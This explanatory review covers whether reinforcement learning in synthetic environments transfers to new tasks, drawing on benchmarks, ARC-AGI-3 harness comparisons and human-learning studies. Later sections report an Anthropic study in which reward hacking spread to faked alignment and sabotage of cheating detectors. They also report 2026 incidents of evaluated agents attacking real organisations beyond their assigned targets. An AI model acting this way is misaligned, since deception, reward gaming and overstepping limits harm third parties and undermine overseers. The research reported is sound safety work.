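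*Spurious Rewards* instead points to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of a piece of text. If the limit is 20 per cent in either direction, a phrase with a probability of 0.9 can fall to 0.72 before the limit applies, but it can never reach the upper limit of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1. For such a phrase, the limit restrains only decreases, so random rewards can make an already common habit more common. Qwen's habit was to reason in the style of computer code. Critics reply that this bias is too small to explain the gains. They think stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

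Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised answers cannot fully explain the improvement. They trained copies of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its development. Early copies barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but hardly at all with random ones. Copies from a final phase, when the model was trained on more carefully selected and task-focused text, sometimes improved greatly with either. Two copies that both scored 3.5 per cent before training reached 8.5 and 55 per cent in their best runs with correct rewards, so copies with the same starting score can differ greatly in how much they can improve.

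Training with random rewards still gives erratic results. In one set of 16 runs, the best run's score rose from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent, but the average gain was only 4.5 points.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random text. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the score of the best of 32 runs on real mathematics problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When they removed the instruction as well, scores stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. The model could improve at arithmetic without practising on arithmetic problems, provided the prompt brought out suitable behaviour.

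Xi and colleagues measured much smaller gains than this in unfamiliar environments, mostly below 10 points. Two further baselines would help explain those gains: a copy of the model trained in the same environment with random rewards, and the untrained model given a few worked examples of the new task. If either did as well as the trained model, practice in the first environment would have taught the trained model little that it needed in the second. The gains might still be useful, but they would depend on what the model had already learned from text, so they would be a poor guide to its performance on tasks that its pretraining barely covered.

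## Does adding synthetic environments widen transfer?

Models trained in one text environment scored only a few points higher in others, or scored lower. Training in many environments at once is a natural remedy. Researchers now generate hundreds of environments, each a piece of software with tools, data and an automatic checker. A few studies have measured how transfer changes as the number of environments grows.

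### The argument from GPT-3

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, compare reinforcement learning today with language modelling before GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Developers used to train a model on general text and then adjust it for each narrow task. GPT-3 learned from so much varied text that it could attempt a new task after reading a few examples, and it often beat the specially adjusted models. Barnett and colleagues expect a similar change in reinforcement learning once developers train models in thousands of varied environments instead of a few. All three work at Mechanize, which sells training environments, so they have a commercial interest in the prediction.

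Barnett and colleagues also estimate how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person spending five minutes on each would need about six years without a break to finish. Raising the computing power used for reinforcement learning to the level of pretraining would take about a thousand times as much practice, which they estimate at roughly 10,000 years of human work.

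Nobody could write that many tasks from scratch, so one proposal is replication training, in which the model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and must write one that behaves identically. Existing software is plentiful, and the original program supplies the right answers.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that good tests are hard to write and that exact copying is unusual in ordinary programming. They also doubt that such training would make a model competent at management or at planning outside software. This doubt weakens the analogy with GPT-3, whose training text varied in subject, purpose and style, whereas 10,000 years of copying programs would be practice at one kind of task. The analogy holds only if the environments differ in ways that matter for later tasks.

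### How a program builds an environment

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe Agent World Model, a program that built 1,000 environments. The language model GPT-5 did the writing, in five steps:

1. Scenario: starting from 100 popular websites, it describes an app or service, such as a music player or a pet-sitting network.
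2. Tasks: it writes ten requests that a user might make.
3. Database: it designs the tables that these tasks need and fills them with invented records.
4. Tools: it writes functions, about 35 per environment, through which an agent can read and change the database.
5. Checker: for each task, it writes a program that compares the database before and after an attempt.

If the database or the tools fail to run, the program sends the error message back to GPT-5 for another try. GPT-5 costs less than a dollar per environment. When GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of the environments, it found bugs in 74 and judged that 14 per cent of the tasks could not be completed.

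One environment imitates the music service Spotify and has 45 tools. In one of its tasks, the agent must find the song "Blinding Lights" by The Weeknd and save it to an existing playlist called "Driving Vibes". The agent first requests the list of tools. It then searches for the song, looks up the playlist, and adds the song to it. When the agent stops, the checker compares the playlist's tracks in the two copies of the database and reports whether the song is in the second copy but not the first.

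GPT-5 grades the attempt using this report and a transcript, giving a reward of 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 for a failure. A malformed tool call ends the attempt immediately and subtracts a point.

The transcript and the database check can each correct the other. If the song was already on the playlist, the checker would report no addition, even though the user has what they asked for. In another case, an agent mistakenly duplicated an event and added a session to the duplicate. Its transcript looked successful, but the database showed that the real event had not changed.

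The method of assigning rewards in training had a large effect on transfer. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on BFCLv3, a benchmark for calling software functions correctly. The model scored 54.9 per cent before training. After training, it scored 64.5 with rewards based on both the checker and GPT-5's reading of the transcript, 55.7 with the checker alone, and 51.9 with GPT-5's reading alone. Adding environments therefore helps little if their rewards are unreliable.

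### Environments without code

A language model can also simulate an environment directly. It reads what has happened so far and the agent's latest action, then writes what the software would have returned. This works even for systems that developers cannot copy or safely experiment on. But every step requires a call to a large model, and the simulation may contradict itself, such as by showing an order as active after the agent has cancelled it.

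Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same tasks and tools, with GPT-5 as the simulator. They tested the trained models on BFCLv3, τ²-bench and MCP-Universe. In τ²-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. MCP-Universe uses real online services. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Model size | Before training | Simulated environments | Environments run by code |
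|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4B | 54.9 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| BFCLv3 | 8B | 53.8 | 52.5 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3 | 14B | 61.3 | 67.7 | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench | 4B | 15.8 | 13.7 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench | 8B | 26.4 | 31.3 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench | 14B | 36.7 | 31.4 | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 4B | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| MCP-Universe | 8B | 6.7 | 6.2 | 11.2 |
| MCP-Universe | 14B | 8.4 | 10.6 | 12.3 |

Code did better in all nine comparisons, though some of the differences are tiny. The MCP-Universe percentages imply a test of 179 tasks, so the smallest model's gain there is one extra task.

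GPT-5 had no special training as a simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained a language model to simulate environments, using more than 10 million records of interactions with real ones in seven domains, including command lines, web search and phone apps. On the team's own test of how closely simulations match real software, the larger version of the model scored only 58.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 scored only 58.3.

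The team then used its simulator to imitate OpenClaw, a platform on which agents handle people's email, files and schedules. OpenClaw was not among the seven domains. The team produced 4,000 practice environments from a small number of real records and trained an agent in them. The agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one OpenClaw benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. The scores were 66.7 and 47.8 when a general-purpose model, Qwen3.6-Plus, was the simulator, so the simulator's special training made a difference.

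This is stronger evidence of transfer for the simulator than for the agent, because OpenClaw was new to the simulator, while the agent had already practised on 4,000 imitations of it. The experiment also did not vary the number of environments, so it cannot show whether 4,000 were better than 400.

Another experiment tested whether training a simulator in one domain improves its predictions in others. The team took a model with no simulator training and used reinforcement learning to train it to predict command-line output. Its score rose by 14.2 points on command lines, 11.8 on web search, 11.5 on software engineering and 5.0 on other tool calls. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes this transfer to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. However, the gains in the other domains appeared within the first ten training steps, and part of the score is for format. The model may have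 quickly learned how to present its predictions, which would be another case of training bringing out abilities that a model already had.

Simulation also makes it easy to vary an environment's behaviour. Developers can tell the simulator to return occasional errors, or to give only part of a result so the agent has to ask for the rest. An agent trained with deliberately difficult search results scored 50.3 per cent, compared with 45.6 per cent for one trained with a live search engine. The team also had the simulator generate fictional worlds, in which an agent has to search because its pretraining text doesn't contain the answers.

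### What happens as the number grows

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest test of whether the number of environments matters. They built 400 environments by hand, each of which generates endless problems of one type, such as sorting numbers, solving Sudoku or integrating a function. The model works out each answer in writing, without running code, and a program checks it. Training starts with the easiest problems in each environment. Whenever the model gets at least 90 per cent right at the hardest level so far, the program adds a harder level.

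The researchers trained four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each set containing all the smaller ones. As the training set grew, all four models did better on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments. Even the single environment could supply unlimited new problems, so a shortage of data cannot explain the difference. Earlier experiments with CoinRun found a similar benefit from variety, with gains continuing beyond 10,000 levels.

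The experiment is weaker evidence of how much each extra environment helps. Going from one environment to four added three, while going from 16 to 256 added 240, so equal gains at each step would mean sharply diminishing returns. The same people also wrote the training and test environments, in the same format. A model trained on 256 environments is more likely to have practised on something very similar to a test problem, such as another puzzle about routes through a network.

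Zeng and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on all 400 environments after it had stopped improving on its original 136,000 training problems. Its average score on six outside benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points. Further training on the original problems added only 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing. The new environments clearly helped, but the comparison does not show that 400 were needed, because it included no model trained on a smaller set.

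Wang and colleagues varied the number of environments used to train tool-using agents. Training in 10 environments made their smallest model much worse, which they attribute to overfitting. With 100 environments it improved substantially, and with 526 it improved further, reaching the scores in the table.

In this experiment, though, the number of tasks grew along with the number of environments. Ten environments contain at most 100 tasks, and each training step used 64. If the ten-environment run lasted the full 96 steps, the model trained on each task about 60 times. It may have done worse because it repeated the same tasks rather than because it saw too few kinds of software. Training in ten environments with several hundred tasks each would help distinguish these explanations.

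Even training in 526 environments did not always improve scores. In the main experiment, the model saw only the most recent part of a long interaction, as many deployed agents do. When Wang and colleagues instead trained and tested the 4B model with its full history, it scored 55.4 per cent on BFCLv3, 15.9 on τ²-bench and 6.2 on MCP-Universe, all within half a point of the untrained model's scores.

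Wang and colleagues also tested models from EnvScaler, another project, which built 191 environments from existing collections of tasks. Training raised EnvScaler's 8B model from 26.4 to 39.4 per cent on τ²-bench but lowered it from 53.8 to 36.8 per cent on BFCLv3. Wang's group suspects that EnvScaler's source tasks overlap with τ²-bench. If so, training on a large set of environments improved performance on familiar tasks but reduced it on others.

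The kind of environment may matter as well as the number. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes 1,827 synthetic environments whose tasks are hard to solve but easy to check. In one, the agent plans a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The price of the second night's hotel determines how much the agent can spend on meals and tickets that day, and how good the restaurants must be. The agent has to search for a long time to find a suitable plan, but a few lines of code can check it.

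The developers trained an early version of their model by reinforcement learning on these synthetic tasks alone. It improved substantially on τ²-bench, MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark, another test of tool use. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning used only code and search environments, showed no such improvement. This suggests that practising search and programming does not prepare a model for other tools. But DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp appears to be a separate model, not a copy trained for this comparison, so other differences between the two could have contributed. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also does not compare different numbers of synthetic environments.

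### One detailed environment

Surge AI, which sells training environments, has made a case for quality over quantity. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model in a single environment, a simulated computer parts shop where the agent works in customer support. The shop has 23 tools and more than 2,500 records, such as customers, orders, products and warranties, many of which depend on one another. Experts wrote the tasks and a list of criteria for each. In training, a language model judges the agent's answer, and the reward is the share of criteria it meets. To pass a task in the test, the agent must meet all of them.

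The shop has some of the pitfalls of real software. Its search tool returns at most ten orders at a time and does not warn that there are more. When asked for all the November orders for a product, GPT-5.2 received exactly ten, the earliest from 18 November, and treated the list as complete. An agent that learns to doubt such a result could do the same with many other tools.

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, for one pass over 1,000 tasks from one shop. Its pass rate on 150 held-out tasks from the same shop rose from 25.4 to 36.8 per cent. The model also gained 4.5 points on part of BFCL, 7.4 on the retail section of τ²-bench and 6.8 on Tool Decathlon, which has 108 tasks across 32 applications.

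Training in a single environment was enough for some transfer, while training in ten of Wang and colleagues' environments made a model worse. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that the detail of the single environment made the difference. GLM 4.6 is about 90 times the size of the model that got worse, and it was trained on at least ten times as many tasks. A fair test would train copies of the same model on the same number of tasks, drawn either from one detailed shop or from hundreds of simple apps.

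### How new are the test tasks?

The three outside benchmarks on which Corecraft training produced gains differ from Corecraft to varying degrees. The retail section of τ²-bench, like Corecraft, involves customer service for a shop, so it tests fairly near transfer. Tool Decathlon is further away, since its applications range well beyond shops. In all three, however, the agent chooses a function from a list and fills in its arguments.

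The same is true of most of the evidence from tool-using agents. The studies by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek and Surge all use at least part of τ²-bench. The study by Wang and colleagues also has MCP-Universe in common with DeepSeek's and part of BFCL in common with Surge's. Good results on these few tests could reflect generally better function calling, without much improvement in handling unfamiliar situations. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has also objected that developers draw on benchmarks when they design environments, which would make the tests even less novel.

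Wang and colleagues made the tests even more like the training. Their agents always used two general commands, one to list the available tools and one to call a tool by name, and the researchers converted all three benchmarks to this format to measure problem-solving rather than compliance with different formats. But the trained models had used these commands throughout training and the original models had not, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the commands. Giving the original models a few worked examples in the same format would show how much.

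The gains fit this explanation. Most of the improvement was in making simple calls correctly. On BFCLv3, the 8B model improved by 26.7 points on the tasks that needed the fewest tool calls, but by only 1.1 on those that needed the most. On tasks with several rounds of conversation, its score rose only from 43.9 to 45.0.

RLVE avoids the problem of a shared tool format because its models use no tools. Its outside benchmarks include competition mathematics and programming, which differ from exercises such as sorting a list but are still self-contained problems with answers that a program can check. None of these studies tests whether practice in many environments helps an agent when the goal is vague, or when nobody has decided in advance what counts as success.

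Generating more environments does not vary the features that the generator gives all of them. Wang and colleagues checked that their 1,000 apps share almost no code and cover many subjects, from insurance claims to veterinary clinics. But every app is a database with tools for reading and changing it, every user has already logged in, and no task calls for a refusal. The effect may be visible in the part of BFCLv3 that tests whether a model invents function calls when it should make none. The 8B model's score there fell from 76.4 to 70.8, though the other two models' scores hardly changed. Wang and colleagues think the likely cause is their reward for correctly formatted calls, which always encourages the agent to use a tool. Adding more apps with the same reward would not reduce that encouragement.

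## How deployed models fare outside their training environments

People bring deployed language models tasks that the builders of their training environments never had in mind, which is the situation the experiments described so far try to imitate. The results can show how far a model's abilities reach, but they seldom show where those abilities came from, because AI companies do not disclose most of their training environments. If a model handles an odd request well, its training environments may have been broad, one of them may have contained an almost identical task, or its pretraining text may have covered the subject. Outsiders usually cannot tell which, and they also lack a score for the same model without training in those environments.

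### Games without instructions

Evaluators can limit the problem by writing tasks that are unlikely to resemble anything in training. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small computer games written for this purpose. Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, argued in 2019 that a test of general ability needs tasks unknown to both the system and its developers.

At each turn, the model receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and chooses an action. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The prompt states only that the model is playing a game and should win. The model must work out what the keys do, which patches of colour are objects, and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely on basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide. The first level of each game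 is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine the rules learned earlier.

The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept the other 110 private. Most of the rules in the private games do not appear in the public ones.

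Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level at first sight. The foundation bases its statement that humans can solve all the games on this test, which does not show that a typical person can. OpenAI, whose models were among those tested, estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

The score depends on how few actions the model needs:

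level score = (actions a person needed / actions the model needed)²

The human action count is that of a middling performer among the people who finished the level, and the ratio is capped at 1.15. Later levels count for more, so the fifth level of a game is worth five times as much as the first. Suppose a game has five levels that each take a person 20 actions, and a model finishes the first three in 40 actions each before getting stuck. It scores 25 per cent on each of those three levels and 10 per cent on the game. If it had finished them in 20 actions each, it would have scored 40 per cent on the game. A low score can therefore reflect extra actions as well as unfinished levels.

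When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the 55 private games used for testing commercial models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose to 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

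While playing, Astra kept notes in its own compact code, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve.

### Why the same model also scored 99.9 per cent

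The score of 62.7 per cent comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that shows it each observation, carries out its actions and controls how much of the past it can see. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses the record when it grows too long. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same private games with this second harness.

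The difference in memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter, well above its best result with the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect about five weeks earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the model could keep its reasoning and a summary of older moves. OpenAI found that without them, the model had to interpret the game from scratch after every action.

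OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the Standard harness tests them on an unfamiliar game and an unfamiliar way of working at the same time. The higher score better predicts how Astra would handle such games in OpenAI's own products, but the lower score allows a fairer comparison between companies. ARC Prize also thinks a truly general system should be able to work from notes alone.

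Only some harnesses allow a fair test of the model. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out software built for the benchmark. In an early trial, a harness that researchers had designed around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0 on another. Much of the skill behind such a result belongs to the people who built the harness. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports nearly perfect scores on the public games with no change to any model's parameters, though ARC Prize has not verified them.

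Comparing scores from different harnesses can make progress look much faster than it was. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news stories, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

Later models have scored higher still. By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. These figures are comparable with Astra's 99.9, since the same list puts GPT-6 at 99.95. Faisal's (2026) news report, *ARC Prize 2026*, gives scores on the Standard harness of 81.2 per cent for Fable 5.2, 70.3 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8 for Gemini 4 Argon. If these secondhand figures are right, the choice of harness changes which model is ahead.

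### Had the models practised on similar games?

Keeping games private stops developers from training on those games, but not from training on thousands of imitations. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting and suggests that it happened with the two earlier ARC tests, which used static puzzles made of coloured grids. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to colours the same way those puzzles do, although the prompt had not mentioned the test or its colours. Its training data had evidently included a good deal of ARC material, whether intentionally or not.

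Claude Opus 5 raises the same question for the games, because Anthropic developed it after the format became public and has not explained its sudden improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's result on those games with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 made a much smaller gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and roughly tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common mechanics, before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

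Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test cannot show what Anthropic trained on. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a weak result on one game may be an accident, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while trailing far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 improved across Witness as a whole. The two accounts are compatible, because practice on puzzle games could help most with close imitations and somewhat with other puzzles.

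Specialised preparation can produce high scores. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, open to systems built for these games, with 72.6 per cent. The private games were new to Astra, so it is unlikely to have succeeded by memorising solutions. But Astra appeared more than five months after the public games, and we cannot tell from its score alone whether it has a general ability to learn rules or has had long practice at learning the rules of grid games. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

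### Sutskever's two students

In Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known argument that test scores overstate a model's general ability. He wanted to explain why models did so well on difficult tests while their economic effect lagged behind. His example was a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

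Pretraining uses almost all the text available, so developers have few choices to make. For reinforcement learning they must decide which environments to build, and Sutskever thinks they are inspired by the tests they want a new model to do well on. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solving every available problem and memorising every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said current models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every past problem and then generate more.

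The argument depends on the claims that developers model environments on tests and that skills learned in those environments carry over poorly. Sutskever presented the first claim partly as hearsay. The second matters because, if the skills carried over well, choosing environments with tests in mind would do little harm, since the model would improve at other work too. Sutskever's example of the second student illustrates what is missing but doesn't explain it, because when asked what that student has, he said only that it was an "it" factor.

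Patel drew two possible lessons from the problem. Developers could add environments that reward taste and judgement, which is the hope behind training in ever more synthetic environments, or they could look for a way of learning that carries more from each environment to the next. The experiments with language models give Sutskever some support, since training in one text environment usually brought large gains there and small gains or losses elsewhere, but those models were much smaller than the ones he was discussing.

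### When people judge the work

If Sutskever is right, a model's work should do better on automatic checks than when judged by a person who has to use it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the two kinds of assessment in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Its code passed tests written by the projects' developers 38 per cent of the time, but METR's reviewers found none of the code they read ready to use as it stood. The agent often failed to write adequate tests of its own, formatted code poorly or made it hard to maintain. Even the code that passed the developers' tests needed an estimated 20 to 30 minutes of further work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would take for the whole task.

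The comparison shows that test results overstated the value of the agent's work, but not that training caused the gap. Tests check whether a program behaves correctly and leave out much of what a project's maintainers want. A human programmer who saw only the tests might neglect the same things. The agent also lacked the context that regular contributors have. To attribute the gap to training, researchers would need to show that it was smaller for a copy trained without automatic checkers.

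Open-ended research is further from the usual training tasks, because part of the work is deciding what counts as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished machine-learning research. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly.

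This fits Sutskever's account well, since programs can check engineering much more easily than whether a finding is convincing. However, the evidence comes from only two case studies. The judges had also worked on the same questions, which made them well informed but may have made them less open to a different approach.

The main reply to Sutskever is that models have improved since November 2025. The METR study used a model from early 2025, and ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from below 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent within six months of the games' release. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96 per cent of levels. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that models learn far worse than people, at least for games of this type. OpenAI also cites GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after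 the model's training text ends. The model had already beaten the first Slay the Spire, so the sequel was fairly familiar.

All of this is consistent with the argument about the two students. The student with 10,000 hours of practice would also do well in next year's programming contest, even though the problems would be new. The students would differ on work unlike a contest, and for that work there is less evidence from human judges, and it is older. Kirgis and colleagues finished their study before Astra appeared, so it doesn't show whether the newer model's gains extend to research.

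### When cheating spreads to other tasks

Training can also carry over in ways developers do not want. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task. In a programming environment, a model might make the testing software report success even though the program does not work. This habit would be mainly a nuisance if it stayed in that environment. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it spreads beyond it.

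Researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in additional training text or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in programming environments that Anthropic had used for real models and knew to be vulnerable to cheating. At about the point in training when the model learned to cheat, its results also worsened on a range of tests of misconduct, although the environments had not rewarded the behaviour those tests measured.

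When researchers asked the model about its goals, its reasoning in half of its responses included plans to appear to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. In another test, the model worked on software for detecting reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the software in 12 per cent of attempts, which would have made cheating like its own harder to catch.

The team then tried ordinary safety training, which rewards answers that people prefer in conversation. The model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in many tasks where it acted as an agent. The safety training also transferred imperfectly, working best in situations like those it had covered.

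The researchers got better results by telling the model in its prompt, during reinforcement learning, that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a method they call inoculation prompting. The model cheated in almost every attempt, but misconduct on the other tests was 75 to 90 per cent lower. They suggest that a model learns from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, so rewarding forbidden cheating reinforces the other behaviour too, and that permitting the cheating weakens this association.

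Both models practised much the same actions for the same rewards, but a change in the description of the task altered what they did elsewhere. The rewarded behaviour alone would not have predicted this difference. Changing the description does not stop the cheating itself, so developers still have to repair the environments. The experiment made cheating unusually likely by teaching the model about it and choosing vulnerable environments, so it shows that cheating can cause wider misconduct but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

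### Agents that acted outside their tests

In 2026, agents in safety tests affected real organisations. On 20 July, OpenAI found that agents being evaluated on their computer-security skills had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, earlier that month. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

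Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during evaluations since April. According to Anadolu Agency, the evaluations were misconfigured. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

The investigations establish that agents reached systems outside their tests and, in OpenAI's case, that many of them worked together, but investigators can only infer why. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Such conclusions can draw on what agents wrote and did, but a model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its choices. Another possible explanation, in the misconfigured tests at Anthropic, is that agents told to attack a practice target did not realise that the system they were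 attacking was real.

A connection between the attack and Anthropic's experiment is unproven, although the agents' interest in the scorer looks a good deal like reward hacking. Proving it would require evidence that these agents had learned to exploit scorers in training, and that agents without that history behaved differently in the same evaluation. The attack could equally be a case of goal misgeneralisation, as with the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, or a simpler failure to recognise where the task ended.

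After the attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in products, and that Astra never did. But in a simulation that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 28 September, an early version of Astra with OpenAI's security filters switched off completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different tasks and possibly different versions of Astra, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Still, Astra's perfect score on a test modelled on one incident was a poor guide to its behaviour in a different one.

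## What practice prepares people for

Psychologists began measuring transfer in people long before anyone trained a neural network. They wanted to know, among other things, whether schoolwork improves attention and accuracy in general or only in the schoolwork itself. They can choose what people practise and compare them with others who did not practise it, which outsiders usually cannot do with a deployed model. But everyone they study already has years of experience that nobody recorded.

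### Transfer through shared elements

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had five people practise marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*. Before and after this practice, the five took similar-looking tests in which they marked words with other pairs of letters, found misspelled words, and picked out the letter A from 500 capitals. Eight other people took three of the tests twice without practising in between. They became 5 to 14 per cent faster but missed more words, so some of any gain in speed comes from retaking a test.

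The practised skill carried over only in part, and speed carried over better than accuracy. Accuracy improved most on words containing *s* and *p* or *e* and *r*, which each share a letter with the practised pair, when the pages were in the same style as the practice pages. In another experiment, one person spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, which cut the time needed by 30 per cent and halved the errors. When that person marked other parts of speech, the time hardly changed and the errors rose from 15 to 50.

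Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only where the two share elements, a view known as the theory of identical elements. An element can be a fact, an eye movement or a habit of thought. In related experiments on judging areas, a person who learned that their guesses for rectangles were too low could make the same correction for triangles.

They had few participants and pages of uneven difficulty, and they called their own experiments rough. Later work has produced more striking examples of narrow learning. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes a student who, after extensive practice, could remember very long strings of digits. When the researchers switched to letters, he could remember only about seven, because he had learned to treat groups of digits as running times, which does not work with letters.

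The theory is hard to refute because it gives no way to list a task's elements in advance. If a habit of correcting low guesses can be an element of two tasks, perhaps a general principle can be too, and then tasks with nothing visible in common might still share an element.

### Principles, and noticing where they apply

In 1908 Charles Judd argued that people transfer principles to new tasks. He had boys throw darts at an underwater target, which appeared slightly out of place because light bends at the water's surface. Boys who had learned about refraction did no better than the others at first, but they adjusted better when Judd changed the depth.

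In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak tested transfer between much more distant topics. Participants had to work out how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Strong rays would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither the tissue nor the tumour. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. Only 8 per cent of people found this solution unaided.

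Other participants first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and a large force would set off the mines, so he sends small groups down different roads to arrive at the same time. When the researchers suggested using the story, 76 per cent of participants found the solution to the tumour problem.

The researchers then withheld the suggestion from some participants. Everyone memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a test of memory, and then tried to solve the tumour problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it. Of the 15 who were not told, only three did, and two of those said they had not thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, so those who failed had the solution in memory but did not see that it applied. When participants memorised only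 the fortress story, about 40 per cent solved the problem before the hint and about three-quarters had solved it by the end. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* later replicated the benefit of a hint.

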